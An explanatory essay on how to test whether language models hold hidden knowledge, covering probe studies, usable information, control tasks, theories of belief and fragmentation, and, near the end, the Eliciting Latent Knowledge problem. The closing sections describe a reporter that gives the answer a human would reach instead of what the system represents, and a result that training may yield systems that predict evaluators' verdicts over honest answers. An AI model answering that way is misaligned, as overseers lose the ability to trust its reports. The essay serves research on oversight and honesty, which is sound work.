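Ties count as failures. A probe that responded only to how familiar the topic is would give every answer to a question the same score, so its K would be 0. This is the main difference between K and the AUROC, which usually pools answers to many questions and would reward such a probe.

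K depends on the scoring method, so the definition allows for hidden knowledge. External methods use only the model's output token probabilities, while internal methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

Full knowledge in this sense is close to the criterion in the first section, with every plausible wrong answer in the contrast set. But K varies only the candidate answers, not the state of the world. It can show that a model ranks Paris above Lyon, but not that the model would have ranked Lyon first if Lyon had been the capital.

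### Who makes the Volvo B58?

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B produced "Volvo" and four wrong answers. The researchers counted "Volvo" as right and added the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", which the model had not given in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

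| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalized probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
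| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

"Volvo" has a higher answer probability than every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs. "Volvo Buses" ranks above no wrong answer, so it adds none. Length normalization takes the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens, so that long answers don't rank lower just for being long. It raises "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, slightly above "Volvo", which leaves only two correctly ordered pairs.

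P(True) does better because the model gives "Volvo Buses" a high score when it only has to check the answer. "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs correctly. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

Only the probe ranks "Volvo" and "BMW" correctly, but all four methods would have ranked "Volvo" and "BMW engines" correctly. If those had been the only candidates, the model would have appeared to have no hidden knowledge. As in the television case, the result depends on the contrast set. This is partly why Gekhman and colleagues sampled the wrong answers from the model itself. A random list of companies would mostly contain answers that any method could reject.

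The probe's perfect score in this example shows only that it ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, because K measures only order. Random scores would put the two right answers on top one time in fifteen. A program that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also get 8/8, because both right answers contain "Volvo" and none of the wrong ones do. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole reference answer, but this question contains only half of it. All the probe's scores are also below 0.5, so anyone who used 0.5 as the cutoff for judging single answers would reject both right ones.

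### What the probes found in three models

The evidence for hidden knowledge therefore has to come from many questions. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions concerned a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. These relations have a single clear answer that is hard to guess. For every question, the researchers did the following:

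1. They took the model's default answer and sampled 1,000 more.
2. They added the reference answer if the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of questions.
3. A different and larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged which answers were right. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements by hand.
4. They scored all the answers with the three external methods in the Volvo table and with a linear probe.

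The researchers trained the probe to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. They took 2,000 separate questions that the model answered correctly by default, and raised the temperature until it also produced a wrong answer. If they had used whatever answers the model gave, most of the right ones would have come from questions it knew and most of the wrong ones from questions it didn't, and the probe might have learned to detect familiar questions instead.

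The probe had a higher average K than any of the three external methods for every model and every type of question, and all twelve differences were statistically significant. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external method, with model averages ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

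### Right answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of the questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues also give a stricter figure of 7.2%, for questions that met three conditions:

- The model produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples.
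- It gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.
- The probe's K was 1.

The 7.2% figure is probably lower than the 9% because the first condition excludes questions where the model gave the correct answer in different words. In the Volvo example, the model never produced "Volvo Buses" but did produce "Volvo", so that question could count towards the 9% but not towards the 7.2%. The second condition can hardly explain the difference, because an answer with a probability of 1% would fail to appear in 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 times.

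Some of these cases may be luck, since a random score would rank one right answer above n different wrong ones one time in n + 1. When a model keeps repeating the same few mistakes, n is small, so a lucky ranking is more likely.

The researchers also used the scores to choose a final answer from the samples.

| How the final answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer | 21.2% |
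| Sample with the highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge choosing among the samples | 44.3% |

Adding the missing answers raised accuracy by about eight percentage points, which suggests that part of the difficulty is producing the answer. But the perfect judge scored 44.3%, so for about a fifth of all questions, the probe ranked a wrong answer highest even though the samples included a right one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of those right answers.

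The study falls short of its own definition in several ways. It used one phrasing per question, although full knowledge requires success on every phrasing. Most of the candidate answers were sampled from the model itself, so a plausible wrong answer that it never gave might have scored higher than the right one. The study tested only three external methods, although the definition covers every possible one. A better external method could narrow the gap, though a better internal method could widen it. One mislabelled answer can change whether a question counts as fully known, and about 9% of the answers that the judge accepted for manufacturer questions were wrong. Sampling and scoring so many answers took so much computation that the researchers used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

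### Right answers just below the top

An earlier study, *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), looked for unexpressed knowledge using token probabilities alone. It defined Hits@k as the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the model's k most likely tokens. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of general facts, Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% on Hits@1 and 57.9% on Hits@5.

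The jump is much larger than the gaps that Gekhman and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence of knowledge. When the right answer is in fifth place, the model has ranked four other tokens above it. With k = 100, the list would have room for all 50 US state capitals, so a model that knew only that the question asked for a state capital could score a hit.

The rule for matching answers is also very loose. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "Hamburg" would match "Magdeburg". On popular entries in a database of books, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8% for k = 100, while the much larger Llama-3-70B scored 44.2%. Tao and colleagues conclude that larger models don't necessarily have richer memories. It seems at least as likely that the measure depends partly on how a model spreads its probability over unlikely tokens.

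The prompts allowed the models to reply "unsure", and Tao and colleagues noticed that the right answer was sometimes the next most likely token. In a second, more informative experiment, they blocked "unsure" and similar replies, and Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the most popular DBpedia entries rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. The gain was smaller for most other models, and Llama-2-70B gained nothing on popular films. On the questions that models newly got right, the correct answer had already been more likely than any alternative except "unsure". However, a model that can't say "unsure" has to give a wrong answer to many of the remaining questions.

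### Hidden knowledge or a badly placed threshold

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the premises of a logical argument and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained a single change that made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe nevertheless separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, on types of argument the probe had not been trained on.

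The researchers then subtracted the model's score for "NO" from its score for "YES" to get what they call the margin. The margin was always above zero, which is why the model always said "YES", but it was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUROC 0.887). Moving the threshold from zero to a higher number, chosen using other types of argument, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins until about half were below zero.

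| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse written answers than the 4-billion-parameter model, largely because 113 of the larger model's answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

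However, a misplaced threshold cannot explain the results in "Inside-Out", because K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score does not change their order. The fairer comparison is between the margin and P(True), since both come from the model's output. On logic problems, the margin almost caught up with the probe at 8 billion parameters, while on factual questions P(True) remained clearly worse than the probe in models of about that size. The tasks may explain this difference, since the prompt of a logic problem contains all the information the model needs, whereas the model has to recall a fact such as the manufacturer of a bus from its weights.

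More worryingly for probes in general, Villuri and colleagues also found that a probe could still separate valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.817 after they removed the premises, presumably because many of the altered sentences sounded less plausible. When the changes only swapped who did what to whom, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so in those cases the model's activations did reflect the link between premises and conclusion.

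They also had models write their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do, prevents a probe from relying on the question's difficulty, but it doesn't rule out clues in the wording of the answers, such as the one in the Volvo example.

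For larger models, the evidence comes mostly from outputs, because outsiders cannot probe the activations of a closed model such as GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures in such models were most common for rare facts and reversed questions. These failures are consistent with hidden knowledge, but the test for storage relied on a cue from Wikipedia, so it shows what a model can produce with help and not what its activations contain.

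### What a model can put into words

Even if the activations distinguish the right answer, the model may be unable to say it. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study of which internal representations a model can report, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model than those in the probe studies. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

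1. For the activations at a given layer, compute how a small change would affect the network's final activations, at the current token and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts.
3. Convert the averages into scores for each token in the vocabulary. This gives, for every token, a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that token now or later.

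The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. It leaves patterns for concepts that the model could mention in many situations, whether or not it is about to do so. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

Researchers found that only a small part of a concept's representation lies in the J-space, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation in the activations representing a typical concept. To test what this part does, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced that item's representation with another's. The new item was among the model's five most likely replies in 59% of trials when they replaced only the part inside the J-space, and in 5% when they replaced only the rest.

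The model can use information without this reportable part. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone inserted a French sentence. So the model's activations still distinguished Spanish from French, and the model acted on the difference, even though its report was wrong.

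In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines all had about the same length. It broke its lines in the right places, but no number for the line length appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared there, and the model answered 46. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. A tester who looked for the number only while the model was writing might have concluded that the model didn't know the length.

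The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, its score fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This suggests that recognizing an answer and producing one depend on partly different representations. The gap between P(True) and answer probability suggests the same. However, the two tests contain different questions, and running the same questions with and without options would give a cleaner comparison.

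Some of the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found may lie outside the J-space, where a probe can read it but the model cannot put it into words. To test this, researchers would have to apply both a probe and the Jacobian lens to the same model and the same questions. They would need to adapt the lens first, because its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many names of people and companies are longer.

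## Why opaque systems get conflicting verdicts

A language model is an opaque system. Researchers can record all its activations, but they don't understand what most of them mean or what the network does with them. Anyone can see which states the valve controller can't distinguish, because it receives only a colour. With a language model, testers have to decide what counts as a difference and how to detect it, and if they decide differently, they can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. In this section, a system discriminates between two cases when its local state differs between them, unless the text mentions its responses.

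### When every prompt has its own state

Suppose a tester treats all of a model's activations as its local state. Different prompts almost always produce different activations, so nearly every prompt gets its own cell. By the basic criterion, the model then knows the answer to every question its prompt settles. Like the eavesdropper in public-key cryptography, it would know the content of a message it could not decrypt, and so would a hard disk storing the same text.

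*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) begins with a similar case, in which an enemy's messages are encrypted and nobody may be able to decrypt them. The messages still have high mutual information with the enemy's plans. Mutual information, introduced by Claude Shannon, is the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The paper instead counts only the information that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

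Let X be what the observer receives, such as activations, and Y what the observer has to predict, such as the right answer. Let V be the set of predictors the observer may use, where each predictor f turns an input x into probabilities for the possible answers. Then

H(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that predictors in V can reach,

H(Y) = the same quantity when the predictors receive no input, and

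usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

A predictor that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of one bit, and one that gives it a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. The set V must allow the observer to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. When V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

The one-bit cipher shows how the choice of predictors matters. The message is 1 only if the ciphertext and key differ, and all four combinations of ciphertext and key are assumed to be equally likely.

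| Input | Predictors allowed | Usable information about the message |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | any function | 0 bits |
| Ciphertext and key | weighted sums, as in a linear probe | 0 bits |
| Ciphertext and key | any function | 1 bit |
| Ciphertext, key and a bit recording whether they differ | weighted sums | 1 bit |

A weighted sum fails on the ciphertext and key because it must give the ciphertext the same weight whatever the key is, but a ciphertext of 1 points to a message of 1 when the key is 0 and a message of 0 when the key is 1. Adding the extra bit solves the problem, though it adds no Shannon information, since anyone could compute it from the other two. As Xu and colleagues point out, computation can create usable information. If a linear probe fails on a network's early layers and succeeds on later ones, the difference may therefore show where the network computes something.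 *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the converse point that activations can contain an answer in a form so nonlinear that little of it is usable.

This removes the absurd result about the hard disk, but someone still has to choose V, the set of allowed predictors. If V contains every function, the model again knows any answer that its prompt determines. If V contains only what the model's own later layers compute, hidden knowledge is impossible by definition, because information counts only if it reaches the output. Linear probes lie between these extremes. A tester with limited data can estimate usable information more reliably with a simple set of predictors like these, but that isn't evidence that the network itself uses its activations linearly.

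Usable information is also an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version that scores single cases, and the score can be negative. If a predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 without the activations and 0.25 with them, the score for that case is −1 bit. So a model's activations could be informative about manufacturers in general but misleading about a particular bus.

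### What the probe contributes

Researchers train probes on labelled examples, so a probe may learn from the labels a distinction that the activations do not make in any useful sense. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Where others had compared probes to thermometers, Hewitt and Liang preferred craftspeople, whose results depend on their tools and skill as well as their materials.

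In a control task, the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the same kind of probe on them. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, each distinct word might get a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only five points, so its 95% is weak evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

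*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to control for position in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether activations taken from that reasoning will lead to a right answer when the researchers insert them elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, leaving position as the only clue. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A tester who suspected a truth probe of detecting familiar topics could likewise shuffle the labels within each topic.

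Control tasks can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.5% on random tags and about 94.3% on real ones. This made it the worst method in the comparison by selectivity, the gap between the two scores, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations usually encode which word the model is reading, and the word determines its random tag, so it is wrong to assume that activations contain nothing about the random tags.

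High selectivity does not settle which property a probe has found. If another property coincides with truth throughout the data, a selective probe may have found that one instead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless takes high selectivity to show that the activations genuinely encode the property in question.

New data can expose a probe that tracks something other than truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier tests of Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes. The original data had sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but none like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that responded only to the familiar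 pairing of Paris with France would fail in this way. Negations are easy to add, but other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online, are harder to separate from truth.

A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that information is present. Researchers alter the activations to find out whether the model uses that information. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark switched a model's pattern for truth to its pattern for falsehood while it judged whether statements were true. If the model's judgements consistently get worse after such a switch, this is evidence that it was using the pattern.

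Interventions are easier to interpret for grammar than for truth. If a researcher changes a network's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". But the effect to expect from changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a truthful system and a deceptive one would both do better with accurate beliefs, though they would say different things. An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A model may also use a pattern for one task and not another. For example, replacing numbers inside Claude changed the line length it reported but not where it broke its lines.

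### Scores that do not sort into cells

So far, two local states have either differed or not. But many readouts give scores, and the tester decides how far apart two scores must be to count as different. Suppose the tester requires a gap of at least 0.05, and a readout gives 0.50 when valve A is open, 0.47 when B is and 0.44 when C is. The readout then doesn't distinguish A from B or B from C, but it does distinguish A from C, because their scores are 0.06 apart.

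No partition fits this pattern, because if A shares a cell with B, and B with C, then all three share one cell. The tester could give every exact score its own cell, but that would credit the system with differences too small for the readout to detect. Sorting the scores into bands would also give a partition, but it would depend on where the bands start. A band from 0.43 to 0.48 puts B with C, while one from 0.46 to 0.51 puts B with A.

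P(w) can be the set of states that the system cannot tell apart from w. The sets for different states may overlap, because the basic criterion doesn't need them to form a partition.

| Open valve | Valves the system cannot rule out | Knows that C is closed | Knows that it knows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | yes | no |
| B | A, B, C | no | no |
| C | B, C | no | no |

When A is open, the system knows that C is closed. But it cannot rule out that B is open, and in that case it would not know that C is closed. So it does not know that it knows. When B is open, the system does not know that C is closed, but it cannot rule out that A is open, in which case it would know. So it does not know that it is ignorant. The earlier result that a system always knows when it does not know an answer therefore depends on the cells never overlapping.

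If the tester chose 0.05 because readings vary at random, taking more readings may help. With independent errors, the average of four readings has half the typical error of one. A threshold of 0.025 would then be reasonable, and the tester could tell all three valves apart. More readings won't help if the readout gives the same number every time.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that human knowledge has a similar structure. His character Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree and cannot judge its height to the nearest inch. Knowledge requires a margin for error, so for any given height, if the tree is one inch taller, Magoo doesn't know that it isn't that height. Suppose Magoo knows this about himself and draws every conclusion that follows from what he knows.

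1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. Assume that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Then Magoo knows that he knows the tree is not 0 inches tall.
3. He also knows that if it were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it is not 0 inches tall.
4. He can therefore conclude that it is not 1 inch tall, and he knows this too.
5. By repeating these steps, he comes to "know" that the tree is not 2 inches tall, not 3 inches tall, and eventually not the height it really is.

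Nobody can know something false, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Williamson rejects the one in step 2. A critic could instead deny that Magoo knows the margin principle for every height, or that he knows everything he could deduce.

The valve readings match Williamson's conclusion, but the limit on Magoo's knowledge comes from his own eyesight, whereas the 0.05 threshold comes from the tester's readout. A better readout might separate all three states without any change to the system.

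### When readouts disagree

The readouts disagreed on the Volvo question from the previous section. Gemma gave "BMW" the highest answer probability, while the probe ranked "Volvo" above it. A tester might treat one readout as authoritative. Someone who will only read the model's replies has good reason to choose its written answers, while an auditor looking for concealed information has reason to prefer a probe. Their purposes justify these choices, but neither choice shows what the model knew. Choosing whichever readout scores best also brings back the problem of unlimited predictors, because a powerful enough predictor will usually score highest.

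Another response is to make knowledge relative to the task. Elga and Rayo (2019) argue in *Fragmentation and information access* that describing people's minds already requires something like this. They list the information available to a person in each situation that calls for a choice.

| Person and situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Jack, who hears his neighbour's name and has to say where she lives | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
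| Jack, who has to name the person in 23-H | nothing relevant |
| A witness choosing from a line-up | the culprit had a thin, bearded face |
| The same witness helping a sketch artist | the culprit had a fat, beardless face |

If Jack simply believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions about her, and if he doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Even if he acquires the belief only when he hears her name, something about him beforehand must explain why he acquires it so easily. If that something is a memory that only some questions bring up, his information is still relative to the question.

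Calling the witness "confused" doesn't solve the problem either, because two equally confused witnesses can accuse different people. Another witness, just as confused as the first, might pick beardless men from line-ups but describe a bearded man to the artist.

GPT-4 resembled Jack in that it could name a celebrity's parent more often than it could name the celebrity when given the parent. An access table describes this without requiring a single verdict on whether the model knows the answer. But a table with one row for every prompt would only list the model's behaviour, so Elga and Rayo want situations narrow enough to capture the differences and broad enough to show a pattern. A probe fits their scheme poorly because their rows describe choices the agent faces, and a model faces no choice when a researcher reads its activations. A row for the probe would describe the model and the probe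 together.

The philosopher David Lewis tentatively held that a person knows something if any one compartment of their mind knows it. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding rule for belief. They think it appropriate to say that a divided person believes something only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with that belief. Under Lewis's rule, a model that answers correctly in just one format could count as knowing the answer, while a rule like Elga and Rayo's would require success in more formats.

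A companion paper by Elga and Rayo, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, gives each situation its own set of probabilities. As the agent's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available. This is one way to describe a model that answers correctly only after writing out its reasoning, since each written step puts it in a new situation.

A model with limited access to its information need not be fragmented. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to information access, deduction and logical omniscience. A model might have one record of a fact that is hard to process in one direction, or it might have two separate records, and its answers could look the same in both cases.

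The remaining response is to deny that the model knows anything. Some sceptics argue that a language model only predicts sequences and so cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth, at least some of the time, as a by-product. But Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to contain nothing that usefully counts as belief. One disagreement between readouts is weak support for denial, since Jack's answers disagree too. The case would be stronger if a model's readouts disagreed on most questions and none stayed accurate when the wording or subject changed.

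### Conditions on a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether something inside a model works like belief. They look inside because the usual way of eliciting honest beliefs from people, paying them according to the accuracy of their forecasts, has no obvious equivalent for a model.

| Condition | What it requires | A difficulty |
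|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model ought to have true beliefs | Researchers can test it only on settled questions |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rewordings and logical combinations | Properties other than truth can be just as consistent |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Marks and Tegmark found different patterns even for affirmative and negative sentences about cities |
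| Use | The model relies on it, as an agent relies on beliefs, in producing its output | The expected effect depends on what the model is doing |

A tester can check coherence without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a representation that gives "even" a probability of 0.7 and "odd" 0.6 is incoherent because the two add up to more than 1. A representation that gave both 0.5 would pass, as would one that recorded what was true in some consistent fictional world, so the representation must also be accurate and the system must use it.

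Whether a model meets the uniformity condition depends partly on the researchers' tools. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers as sentences grew logically more complex. A method that accounted for this might find one consistent representation where today's probes find several. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the condition as pragmatic, since it is meant to ensure that the representation is useful to people. But by this standard, a better method could bring a model closer to counting as having beliefs, even if the model itself had not changed.

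These conditions are in tension with Elga and Rayo's approach. The witness's beliefs are incoherent but still worth describing in detail. A model that could recall a fact in only one direction would score lower on coherence, whereas an access table would record where the information is available. The conditions seem better suited to finding a single signal that a monitor can rely on everywhere, and the table to predicting what the model will do on a particular task.

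A representation that met all four conditions would be evidence of belief, but knowing an answer requires more than believing it. A generally accurate representation could still wrongly rank "BMW" above "Volvo", or rank "Volvo" first by luck.

### Information that nobody uses

Flint (2021), in a series of forum posts titled *The accumulation of knowledge*, starts from physics instead of belief. Flint asks how anyone could test a claim that knowledge is accumulating in a particular part of a closed physical system.

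Mutual information is too generous a test of knowledge. Light from an object reaches a computer's camera, but it also strikes the computer's case and may leave microscopic traces there, so the case could pass the test too. A later proposal looks at how a computer's detailed physical state relates to the digital state it implements. In a comment on *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a reader objects that the physical state fixes the digital one, so their mutual information is just the amount of variation in the digital state. The post's author concedes that the proposal doesn't solve the problem of self-knowledge. A similar objection applies to measuring the mutual information between a language model's prompts and its activations. Since the prompt fixes the activations, the result measures how much they vary, not whether they help answer any question.

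*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, another post in the series, focuses on action instead and proposes measuring knowledge by how much worse a system performs when its surroundings are suddenly switched. Suppose a computer-driven go-kart uses a camera to plan its turns. Just as it enters a right turn, someone freezes the world and substitutes a left turn. The kart performs worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, because it has already committed to turning right. A simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course does equally well after the switch, because it had no model of the turn.

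This test gives the intuitive result for a third kart, which bumps into walls like the simple one but stores all its sensor data on a hard drive. The recording has very high mutual information with the track, but the switch does not change how the kart drives.

In the counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action depended on the map, so the test detects no knowledge, although anyone aboard could have seen knowledge accumulating. One reader replies that the hard drive should be treated the same way, because someone could retrieve it and reconstruct the track. The reader suggests that the two cases differ in how much computation it takes to extract something useful, which is close to the idea of usable information. Another comment proposes a definition relative to an agent, in which the map contains knowledge for a navigator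 to the extent that the navigator can steer by the coastline while looking only at the map.

If a language model has hidden knowledge that it never acts on, a behavioural test will miss it, but a probe can read it, much as a navigator reads a coastline from a map. The dispute over whether the model or only the probe then knows the answer is again about where to draw the system's boundary.

### What the system represents and what a person would conclude

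All the tests of probes so far need some questions whose answers the tester knows. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which concerns questions where the system may have information that the tester lacks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in a system's activations that robustly point to the truth.

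In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's activations and answers questions about the room. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two possible reporters. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents, and the human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the camera image.

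| State | Camera image | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief has taken it and hacked the camera | diamond | yes | no |

The predictor's local state may differ between these two states, but a person who sees only the image cannot tell them apart. They therefore belong in the contrast set, but the person cannot label them correctly for testing or training. The two reporters do equally well on every case the person can check.

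Early in 2022, the center invited proposals for training a direct translator. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes. Its account of the results gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes two states that the human simulator treats as the same. But a reporter could use the predictor's activations as random numbers to pick among stories that fit the image. Its answers would differ between the two states for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

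Another proposal was to penalize sudden changes in a reporter's answers during training. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, faster on each attempt, until the whole movement fits between two frames. The human simulator's answer is "gone" on every slower attempt and then switches abruptly to "safe", while the direct translator's answers barely change. The penalty works only if similar activations represent similar situations. If the predictor stored its information as sentences, inserting "not" would change the activations slightly but the situation they represent greatly, and the direct translator's answers would be the ones that changed suddenly.

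*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on training systems to answer honestly. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if the system's own model of the world makes it the most probable answer. Suppose an evaluator rewards right answers and makes no mistakes during training, but would make mistakes in some other circumstances. An honest system and one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts earn the same reward throughout training. If the training method doesn't favor some optimal systems over others, it may produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own.

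The theorem for a perfect evaluator shows that training may fail, but not how likely failure is. Real training methods are also more likely to produce some systems than others, for instance those that are easier to learn. This could favour honesty, but the center's counterexamples include cases where simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from methods that examine a system's internals, but these methods would have to overcome the earlier objections to probes.

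Their model assumes that developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about sunshine refers to something both represent. The Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Without such a mapping, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. A tester can sort possible states of the world by the answer to "Is the diamond there?", but the system may not represent diamonds or being there, only something else that predicts the camera image equally well.
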